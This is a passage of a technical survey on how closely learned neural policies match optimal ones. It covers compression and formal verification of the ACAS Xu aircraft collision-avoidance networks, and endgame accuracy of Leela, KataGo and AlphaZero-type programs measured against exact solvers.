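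Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a table of 120 million states and 600 million costs. The table took up more than 2 GB even after engineers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. Older avionics, which are cheaper to keep than to replace and recertify, would need a version smaller than about 120 MB. A single network with 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. Julian and colleagues therefore split the states by nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network runs for each state, which made the set of 45 slightly faster than the table.

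In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal costs, so even a network that matches the costs closely can pick the wrong one. The single network, trained on ordinary squared error, reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better.

This network chose a different advisory from the table in only about 2% of all states. Since it got at least 6% of the turns wrong, turns can make up no more than about a third of the table. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), also reports that the network changed the two best advisories or their order in 24% of states. This matters when the sensors are uncertain, because ACAS Xu then averages the costs over several possible states, and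 an error in the cost of the second-best advisory can change the final choice.

### Agreement where a turn is needed

The array of 45 small networks became a standard test case for researchers outside the project. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks, one for each previous advisory, with ACAS Xu tables. They counted agreement separately for the states in which the table reports "clear of conflict" and those in which it orders a turn:

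| Network | Agreement on "clear of conflict" | Agreement on turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An average over all states would hide the results in the second column. If 95% of states were clear of conflict, Network 1 would agree with the table in 0.95 × 97.76 + 0.05 × 57.44 = 95.7% of states, even though it gets more than four in ten turn states wrong. A rule that never orders a turn, and so never prevents a collision, would score 95%. If 97% of states were clear of conflict, that rule would score 97% and the network 96.6%.

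Even the separate figures don't give the optimality gap because, like any agreement rates, they don't measure how serious each error is or how often aircraft reach the state where it occurs. The table contains the costs needed to weigh each error, but Boniol and colleagues report only the counts.

### A probable mismatch between networks and tables

Boniol and colleagues almost certainly didn't use the table the networks were trained on, so the figures don't measure how faithfully the networks copied it. Their tables have nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, or about 450 million in total, compared with 120 million in the training table. They also have ten values of τ instead of nine. Boniol and colleagues cite the 2020 standard for ACAS Xu, whereas the public networks come from an early prototype. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect changes to ACAS Xu between versions,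 which Boniol and colleagues don't discuss.

Outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating the comparison with the right table. When Jia and Rinard asked for the training data, the networks' creators replied that they couldn't release it for regulatory reasons (*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, 2021).

Two details of the comparison could inflate the disagreement further. First, each network covers a single value of τ, and Boniol and colleagues don't specify whether they tested it only on states with that value. Second, Julian and colleagues removed from the training data a penalty on reporting "clear of conflict" while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. They did this because the penalty created jumps that the networks fitted poorly, then added it back to the networks' outputs. A test that left it out would find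 too few turns. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty never applies when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the network for that case also agreed on no more than 70% of turns.

The 57–70% figure is therefore probably too low as a measure of copying accuracy, by an unknown amount. The general pattern, that errors are more common among turns, is better supported, because Julian and colleagues found it when they compared their single network with its own table. About 2% of all advisories were wrong, but 6–10% of the turns were.

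### Simulated collisions

Julian and colleagues also simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors to test how the errors affect flight. They counted near mid-air collisions (the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically), alerts, and reversals (the system changes the direction of a turn).

| System | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
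|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 14.7 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First array of 45 networks | 18.5 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Array with the penalty applied outside the networks | 15.6 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Final array | 14.5 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first array had a quarter more near collisions than the table, and the final array had about as many as the table. These results come closer to measuring the optimality gap than any agreement rate does. But they are averages over one set of simulated encounters, so they give little information about rare situations.

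The final array's small advantage over the table may be due to chance. The single large network had a larger advantage in an earlier set of 1.5 million encounters, with 12.7 near collisions per 100,000 compared with 15.5 for the table it copied. No policy can beat the optimal policy in the model for which it is optimal, but the simulated aircraft don't follow that model exactly. They also fly between the grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry and the network's output changes smoothly. In one example, the network issued a turn advisory seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a collision.

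### Properties of a single advisory

Simulations can't cover every state, so researchers have tried to prove properties of the networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that checks properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network outputs a turn command". Each neuron in the ACAS Xu networks outputs either zero or its weighted input. For any given choice of which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations. Reluplex searches through these choices for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds for every input in the specified range.

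A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Reluplex can rule out most of them in groups, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition turned the ten Reluplex properties into 186 tests and gave each verification program just under two minutes per test.

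*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks fail the check for the second of the ten properties.

Jia and Rinard avoid the search by rounding every input to a grid point before it reaches the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a computer can try them all. For networks they trained on a table from a simplified open-source system, trying all 860,672 inputs took less than a second. This method also avoids mistakes caused by rounding inside the verification program, because it runs the network exactly as the aircraft would.

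All these properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single input and its output. A network could output a turn advisory whenever an intruder is straight ahead and still cause a collision, because the turn comes too late or the next advisory reverses it. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property, which depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

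### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks never lead to a collision. They began with every possible collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and with no vertical separation, and divided these into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion. For each group, a program works backwards:

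1. Run the equations of motion back by one second, to find every state from which the last advisory would have led to the collision.
2. Round those states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which a network really issues that advisory.
3. Repeat from the remaining states, one second at a time.

If no states remain, the collisions in that group can't happen. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a path from the start of an encounter to a collision. Rounding could have created a false path, so Bak and Tran replay the path with exact inputs. If the aircraft don't collide in the replay, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and search again.

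The assumptions favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Real conditions are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions can't be safe in general.

The program usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder and begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but can't get out of the way. In a more worrying one, the intruder approaches from behind, and the networks' advisory turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it is already moving away from it. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just before the collision, when the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. The two angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends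 of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), provided the system rounds its inputs to their grid. They found a collision just below that range, at 964 feet per second. Random testing would probably have missed it. In 150 million simulated encounters with changing vertical separation, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second.

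The original table was not tested on the same encounters. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable from the distance at which the system switches on, in which case the table would have failed too. The results show that the networks are unsafe in these conditions, but not how much of the danger comes from compressing the table into networks.

### A limit on the probability of a collision

If pilots can hesitate and intruders can manoeuvre, almost any system will fail a test of whether a collision is possible. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), by Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz of Reluplex), Julian and colleagues, instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a collision. Its networks come from VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on the version of ACAS X that issues climb and descent instructions.

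The method divides the states into cells and uses a verification program to list every advisory that the network could issue in each cell. It then applies a form of value iteration, with the probability of a collision in place of the return, and assumes the worst wherever it lacks detail. If a network might issue either of two advisories in a cell, and they lead to a collision with probabilities of up to 3% and 8%, the method assigns 8% to the whole cell. If a single movement of the aircraft could end in any of several cells, it uses the most dangerous one. As long as the model of the aircraft is right, the true probability of a collision can't be higher than the result.

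Large cells make the limit too pessimistic, but small ones take too long to check. Katz and colleagues therefore split cells only along the boundaries between advisories and where the danger changes quickly. Checking the networks' advisories this way took about 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours with equally small cells everywhere.

In their model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. The pilot responds one second late, and after an order to climb or descend there is a 20% chance that the aircraft accelerates the wrong way. The guarantee depends on these numbers. It bounds the probability of a collision, which is different from the optimality gap because even the optimal policy can't prevent every collision in such a model.

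### Falling back on the table

One way to remove the networks' errors is to store a correction for each. A computer runs the network on every state in the table and, wherever the network's advisory differs from the table's, saves the table's advisory in a list called a safety net. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the state isn't there. Together, the list and the network reproduce the table exactly, even if the network is bad, though a worse network needs a longer list.

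Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built this for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. The networks were right in 97.77% of the vertical states and 99.65% of the horizontal ones. Including the corrections, the vertical system took up 223 MiB and the horizontal one 4.8 MiB. Each answer took less than 0.05 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and the system needs one answer per second.

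Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table, but the full table covers far more states and also stores the costs, while their networks learned only which advisory is best. A plain list of the best advisories, at one byte per state, would take about 35 MiB for the vertical system and 2 MiB for the horizontal one. That is less than the networks and corrections together, so the version they built saves no space. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, so the method may still save space.

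The guarantee also covers only the grid points. For states between them, the system uses the nearest grid point. In 2021, Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net that covered whole regions of the continuous state space, but only for a single value of τ and fixed speeds.

### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues replace the networks with a binary decision diagram that stores the advisories. They write each state as 30 bits, and the diagram tests one bit at a time and branches on its value. Where two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once. This method suits ACAS Xu because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. For example, if the intruder is far enough away, testing a few leading bits of the distance can determine the advisory for millions of states.

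The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its questions. For one of the five tables, reordering the questions reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Boniol and colleagues then converted the diagrams into ordinary program code and checked it against every entry in the tables.

| Storage for one previous advisory | Memory | Average time | Slowest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs |
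| Networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs |
| Networks with a safety net | at least 65 MB | not measured | not measured |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.5 µs | 2,640 µs |

The times are for a desktop computer, and the 65 MB comes from an earlier thesis that held one of the state variables fixed. On a BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, the diagram averaged 7 µs and the networks 514 µs. All five diagrams together take up about 12 MB, well below Julian and colleagues' target of 120 MB. On these figures, the advisories could have fit into memory without the networks' approximation error.

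However, the diagrams also omit the costs and store only the best advisory for each state. ACAS Xu needs the costs to account for several intruders in one decision and to average over possible states when sensor readings are uncertain. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The original networks approximate the costs, so the diagrams can't yet replace the networks in every role.

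### Is the table the intended optimum?

An exact copy of the table also copies any mistake in the model behind it, and engineers have already had to correct that model. Julian and colleagues found that the first table often interrupted a series of turns with a premature "clear of conflict", and they trained their later networks on a revised version. ACAS Xu also adjusts the costs during flight, for instance to avoid ending a strong turn too early. The policy in use therefore differs from the solution to the original decision process.

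Some of the differences come from simplifications that made the problem solvable. The table assumes the system knows the exact state, but real sensors are noisy. Averaging the costs over the possible states is reasonable, but it would be optimal only if all the uncertainty disappeared after the next advisory. The table also covers only one intruder. With several intruders, ACAS Xu can add up the costs for each or consider only the worst, but neither method is guaranteed to give the best joint decision.

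Pilots and intruders are harder to model. VerticalCAS uses random accelerations to represent people who may see each other and react. If real pilots ignored advisories more often than the model assumes, turning earlier might be better, and the model's optimal policy would be wrong for real airspace. Comparing a network with the table could not reveal this error.

Boniol and colleagues tested the tables themselves against the ten Reluplex properties, which describe what aviation experts expect of the system, and four properties failed for at least one previous advisory. Two of these failures are less surprising, because the competition applies each of those properties to only one network and they may never have been meant for other previous advisories. Researchers routinely check the other two on all 45 networks. Either the properties are too strict or the table behaves badly in the states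 where they fail, and Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the properties or the table should count as the correct specification. A network that satisfies such a property may therefore be a better collision-avoidance system even if it copies the table less accurately.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, applicants have to verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft against the model's requirements. They also have to show that the model behaves stably across all the conditions it is designed for, including unusual ones, and put a numerical limit on how much worse it may do on new inputs than in training. According to the guidance, the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be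 useful for large networks.

When a network copies the ACAS Xu table, the table can serve as the requirement. Christensen and colleagues argue that a network with a safety net then meets the main objectives automatically, because every grid point has been checked and every error corrected. They don't report that EASA has accepted this reading. A third issue of the guidance, still a proposal in August 2026, would split the objective on new inputs into a limit derived in advance and a check of the finished model. Christensen and colleagues claim to satisfy only the check.

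SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for learned components, ARP6983 or ED-324 (Christensen and colleagues cite it as AS6983). Meanwhile, researchers have shown that some learned components, including one that reads runway signs, can pass through the existing certification process up to level C, the middle of a five-level scale on which A is the most critical. A learned ACAS Xu would be above level C because a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic.

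## Chess and Go programs compared with perfect play

Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. Researchers can use these solutions to count how often a program that learned chess by playing against itself chooses a wrong move. They can do the same for some Go puzzles and for small games such as Connect Four.

In a two-player game, a policy's return also depends on the opponent. Perfect play assumes that the opponent replies as well as possible, so the value of a position is the best result that the player to move can guarantee against any opponent. In chess, this value is a win, a draw or a loss. A perfect player always gets at least this value, but it may miss chances to beat a weak opponent, because a drawn position can have several drawing moves and perfect play doesn't favour the one that is hardest to answer.

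### Solving endgames backwards

The solutions are stored in tables called tablebases. As Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* explains, they come from retrograde analysis, which starts with finished games and works backwards. For a given set of pieces, a computer lists every legal arrangement and labels each one:

1. A position is a loss if the player to move is in checkmate.
2. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent.
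3. A position is a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent.
4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 until no more positions get a label. The rest are draws.

Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the computer has to first solve the endgames they lead to. The method is similar to the backward pass Laidlaw and colleagues used on video games, except that in chess what is good for one player is bad for the other.

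Silverman (2019), in *Chess Engine Update*, puts the number of positions with seven or fewer pieces at 423,836,835,667,331. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece tablebase, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Tablebases record whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss, and they may also record one of two distances. Depth to mate is the number of moves to checkmate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. Distance to zero is the number of moves until the next capture or pawn move, which matters because a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

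### How an AlphaZero-type program chooses a move

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the best earlier programs. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and KataGo, a Go program, are open-source successors. All three programs use a neural network with two outputs. The policy output, often called the policy network, gives a probability for every legal move. The value output, or value network, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

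The program combines the two in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of the positions examined after that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and C is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path. Once it has used up its budget, it normally plays the move it tried most often.

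The second term directs the search towards moves that have a high probability under the policy network but that the search has rarely tried. Suppose N = 100. A move with P = 0.35 that the search has tried 49 times gets a bonus of 0.07C, while a move with P = 0.05 and 4 tries gets 0.1C. The search tries the less probable move next unless its Q is lower by more than 0.03C.

Training uses the same search. After each game of self-play, the program adjusts the policy network to match how often the search tried each move, and the value network to match the final result.

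### Leela in endgames with three and four pieces

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compares Leela's moves with a tablebase in nine endgames. It counts a move as a mistake if it changes the outcome under perfect play, turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. It leaves out positions where every move leads to the same outcome, since no mistake is possible there.

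They tested two networks from the same series, each with and without a search of 400 steps. The weak one, with a self-play rating of 1717, had received only 60 updates since it began with random play. The strong one had a rating of 3062. With three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search and none with it. The counts for four pieces are larger:

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network | Weak with search | Strong network | Strong with search |
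|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Total | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 47,581 | 714 |

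The weak network alone was wrong in 10% of positions and the strong one in 0.23%. With search, the strong network made about one mistake in 29,000 positions. Search can also make up for a lot of missing training, since in queen against rook the weak network with search made fewer mistakes than the strong network without it. (Haque and colleagues also published percentages for wins and draws separately, but some contradict these counts. In pawn against rook, for example, the error rate in winning positions doubles when search is added, although total mistakes fall from 13,227 to 196.)

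A program with no mistakes on this measure could still fail to win, because the counts treat each position as if the fifty-move clock had just been reset. If the program moved its rook back and forth in a winning position, every move would count as preserving the win until the fifty-move rule ended the game in a draw. Haque and colleagues list measuring how often Leela would run into the rule as future work.

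### Why mistakes gather in rare positions

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by decision depth, which is the depth to mate in a winning position and, in a drawn one, the length of the longest loss a wrong move could lead to. Without search, the strong network made more mistakes at depths with few positions. Haque (2021) reports in her thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, that accuracy was more closely related to the number of positions at a depth than to the depth itself.

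One would expect this from a network that learns from examples, because training reduces the average error over the positions that come up in self-play, and rare kinds of position contribute little to that average. In the terms of the commuter example, this would be mostly estimation error. The evidence is indirect, however, because the numbers measure how common each depth is in the tablebase, and Haque and colleagues didn't count how often Leela had met such positions in training.

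With 400 steps of search, the strong network made no mistakes at shallow depths in queen against rook, no matter how poor its first choice was, because the search could follow the line to its end. The remaining mistakes were all at greater depths, where the program still had to rely on its value estimates.

### When search replaces a correct move

In one of the positions that Haque and colleagues examined, advancing a pawn to d4 wins and moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy network gives a slightly higher probability to the pawn move (0.356) than to the king move (0.348), so Leela plays the right move without search. But the value network gives a slightly higher value to the position after the king move (0.146) than to the position after the pawn move (0.105).

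The two probabilities are almost equal, so the bonuses in the search formula are too, and the value estimates determine which move the search tries more often. Leela picks the king move up to 1,600 steps, although at around 1,500 steps the pawn move's total score becomes consistently higher and the search begins to try that move more. At 2,200 steps the tree is deep enough to confirm the win, so Q for the pawn move jumps. Leela plays the pawn move from 2,700 steps on.

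Search helps when the value network is right and the policy network is wrong. In one such position, the policy network preferred a drawing queen move to a winning one, but the value network rated the drawing move 0.007 and the winning move 0.348, and a few steps of search corrected the choice. Haque concludes that search does worse than no search when the value network's errors are large throughout the part of the tree being searched. In the chess endgames she and her colleagues studied, a deep enough search eventually found the right move, although one position needed about 12,000 steps.

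### A fifth piece

Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to five pieces and to Stockfish, which has a much smaller network and a different search. They set both programs to a rating of 2850, and their version of Leela was less accurate than the strong network above. With queen and king against a lone king, for instance, it made 173 mistakes without search, while the strong network made none.

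Over all the four-piece positions tested, Leela without search was wrong 0.9% of the time. In a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endgames, it was wrong 1.7% of the time. Leela's rate was highest with bishop and knight against a pawn, at 3.4% in winning positions and 3.6% in drawn ones. Stockfish's rate rose less, from 1.5% to 1.6%. The five-piece endgames aren't simply the four-piece ones with a piece added, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of pieces alone.

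Some of the mistakes would surprise a human player. Stockfish's network made 2,388 mistakes in winning positions where White had a queen and rook against a single pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of these positions, compared with 57.5% of the positions the network got right. A search of 400 steps greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the endgames where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

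### KataGo and an exact solver

Go has no tablebases like those for chess, but some endgames split into areas that don't affect one another. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and then find the order in which to play them, even when the full solution is over 60 moves long. Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver in *Analysing KATAGO* to test KataGo on 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even the smallest mistake loses the game.

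The strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58.2% of the problems without search and 73.6% with a search of 100 steps, which Go programmers call visits. A weaker network scored 40% and 43.6%. Husna and Müller also had the solver play out several problems perfectly and tested KataGo on 126 positions from those games. These positions are easier, with fewer contested points and often four to ten winning moves instead of one or two. The strong network got 94.3% of them right without search and 98.3% with 100 visits.

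KataGo played whole endgames from these positions against the solver, with 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8% of them. A lower figure is expected because a single mistake loses the game. If every move had an independent 1.7% chance of being wrong, a player would lose about one in ten won positions within six moves.

Husna and Müller found that more search didn't reliably help when they doubled the budget ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the hard problems, while the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with deeper search. In another, only one move wins, and KataGo estimated every move's chance of winning at less than 40%. After 25,600 visits, nearly all of its search was going to a losing move.

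The chess searches eventually corrected their mistakes because they found a forced win. In these Go problems, the end of the game is much further away, and the value network gives winning and losing moves similar scores, so additional visits mostly add more unreliable estimates to the average. KataGo plays especially poorly in long corridors of similar value, where it often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

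The book's problems were composed to be difficult, so the 73.6% isn't KataGo's error rate in ordinary games. The problems also don't show how badly KataGo can do, because they weren't designed to exploit it, unlike opponents trained to beat it.

### Awari, Connect Four and Chomp

Programs can seem perfect when people can compare them only with imperfect players. Awari is a board game in which players sow seeds around a row of pits and capture them. According to Husna and Müller, its top programs, Marvin and Softwari, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, respectively. Both had a reputation for nearly perfect play until John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game in 2002.

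Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained their own AlphaZero-type programs on two games that have exact solvers, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues trained each program three times, had it play 60 games against itself, and compared its moves with the solver's.

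All 60 Connect Four games contained mistakes, with the first usually coming within the opening two moves. The program agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves. This test is stricter than the one for Leela, because a win that takes longer than necessary also counts as a mistake. But some mistakes did more than delay a win. In one example, the program started outside the middle column, which is the only winning first move.

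In Chomp, agreement was 60.9% on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board, and the first move was wrong in every game. The example games on square boards, however, were perfect. On a square board, the first player has a simple way to win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such rule works on the rectangular boards.

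Kong and colleagues tested whether better training signals would help by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the network for favouring the solver's moves. They left the size of the network and the search unchanged.

| Game | Agreement in full games | Games without a mistake | Agreement on sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, ordinary training | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
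| Connect Four, with solver's help | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10, ordinary training | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver's help | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, ordinary training | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver's help | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |

On the 10×11 board, the network is evidently large enough for perfect play from the starting position, so approximation error can't explain why ordinary training failed there. But the same program was wrong in 6 of 35 positions that Kong and colleagues reached by random moves. A program that always plays the opening correctly rarely reaches the positions that follow an error, so it has less chance to learn how to play them. The sampled sets are small, with 34 to 56 positions each, and the training runs were short, at 7,000 games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four.

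### Learning from results or from the next position

One possible cause of the failures is that AlphaZero trains its value network on the final results of games played by an imperfect program. In the ordinary Connect Four games, Kong and colleagues found 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%). If such games enter the training data, they train the network to rate lost positions as good. That share rose to 17.4% with the solver's help, so misleading game results can't be the whole explanation.

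Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested value iteration with a neural network in place of a table of values. This method sets training targets without waiting for the game's result. For each position, it takes the value network's estimate of the position after each legal move, reverses the sign, and uses the highest result as the target. A blunder twenty moves later therefore doesn't directly affect the target.

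Boige and colleagues compared it with AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, here 7×7. Both methods used the same amount of training data and the same number of updates. They trained the simpler method 20 times on each game and AlphaZero five times at each of five search budgets, from 32 to 512 steps, and measured three things against exact solvers:

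- the average error of the value estimates, for Connect Four on 1,500 positions from random play;
- the average regret, which is the value lost by the chosen move, the same quantity that adds up to the optimality gap;
- the share of games against the solver that ended worse than they should have, starting from 406 openings in Connect Four and 128 in Hex.

Approximate value iteration learned more accurate values than every version of AlphaZero in both Connect Four and Hex. Its regret and error rate against the solver were close to those of the best AlphaZero versions on Connect Four and lower than those of every version on Hex. In matches against AlphaZero with 512 steps, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it averaged −0.09 on Connect Four and 0.38 on Hex. It looks only one move ahead, so a decision in Connect Four takes at most 7 network evaluations instead of 512.

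Training a network on its own estimates can make errors grow, because taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. But none of the 20 runs diverged in either game. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may help, since an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other a move earlier, but they haven't tested this.

The method's advantage shrinks on larger games. On Othello and 9×9 Go, it lost to MiniZero, an AlphaZero-type program with a 200-step search. But MiniZero played better when Boige and colleagues kept its search and replaced its value estimates with the method's. Nobody has a practical exact solver for these games, so the matches don't show how far either program is from perfect play.

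### Finding errors in unsolved positions

For most chess positions there is no answer to look up, but some pairs of positions must have the same value. If a program gives them different values, at least one is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in Leela with a search of 400 steps. They used four checks:

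- **Board transformations:** without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Recommended moves:** playing the best move shouldn't change the expected result.
- **Forced moves:** the same is true when only one move is legal.
- **Position mirroring:** swapping the two sides' positions gives an equivalent game.

| Check | Positions | Values differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
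|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

If two estimates of the same value differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more, whatever the true value is. Large contradictions are rare, but some affect play. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero.

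Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest contradictions, found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The rates in the table therefore depend heavily on how researchers choose the positions.

Passing all four checks doesn't prove that the values are right, since a program that rated every position as a draw would pass them. The recommended-move check is essentially a test of the Bellman equation, so equal errors before and after a move cancel, as they do in the Bellman error. Contradictions concern values, so they don't always mean that the program would choose a wrong move.

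### From endgames to whole games

Nobody knows the value of the starting position in chess, and exhaustive search won't find it soon. Haque cites an estimate of at least 10¹²³ lines of play. We can't assume that a mistake rate of one in 29,000 with four pieces also holds with 32. In the simplest endgames, even a short search can often reach the end of the game, while in the middlegame the program has to rely on its value network. Husna and Müller note that some five-piece endgames are far too difficult for the strongest Leela network, even with deep search.

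Endgames might make Leela look worse than it is. Every self-play game passes through the opening, but few reach any particular endgame, so the network may have trained much less on those positions. A tablebase also counts each position once, including many that competent players would never reach. A chess program can also consult a tablebase during play, in which case its own endgame mistakes don't affect the result.

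The results of whole games provide some evidence of mistakes. Two perfect players starting from the same position always get the same result. Haque and colleagues point out that the best AlphaZero-type programs get varying results against themselves, so they must make mistakes. Suppose a program plays itself 100 times from the starting position, with 90 draws and 10 wins for White. If perfect play leads to a draw, Black made a mistake in each of the 10 losses. If it leads to a win for White, White made a mistake in each of the 90 draws. At least 10 games must therefore contain a mistake, but many more could, because a mistake by one side can cancel a mistake by the other.

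## Learned controllers with a bound on their distance from the optimum

For many machines, a computer with enough time can calculate the best action in any one state. Engineers do this in model predictive control (MPC), which began in the process industries in the 1970s and has since spread to cars, drones and robots. When the calculation is too slow for the machine, they can train a neural network to imitate it. Several methods limit how much worse the network's actions can be than the calculated ones.

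### Model predictive control

An MPC controller repeats three steps many times a second:

1. Measure the current state, such as a car's speed and roll angle.
2. Use a model of the machine to find the plan, or sequence of actions, with the lowest total cost over the next few steps or seconds, within the limits on actions and states.
3. Apply only the first action of the plan, then start again.

The cost usually adds up the squared distance from a target and the squared control effort.

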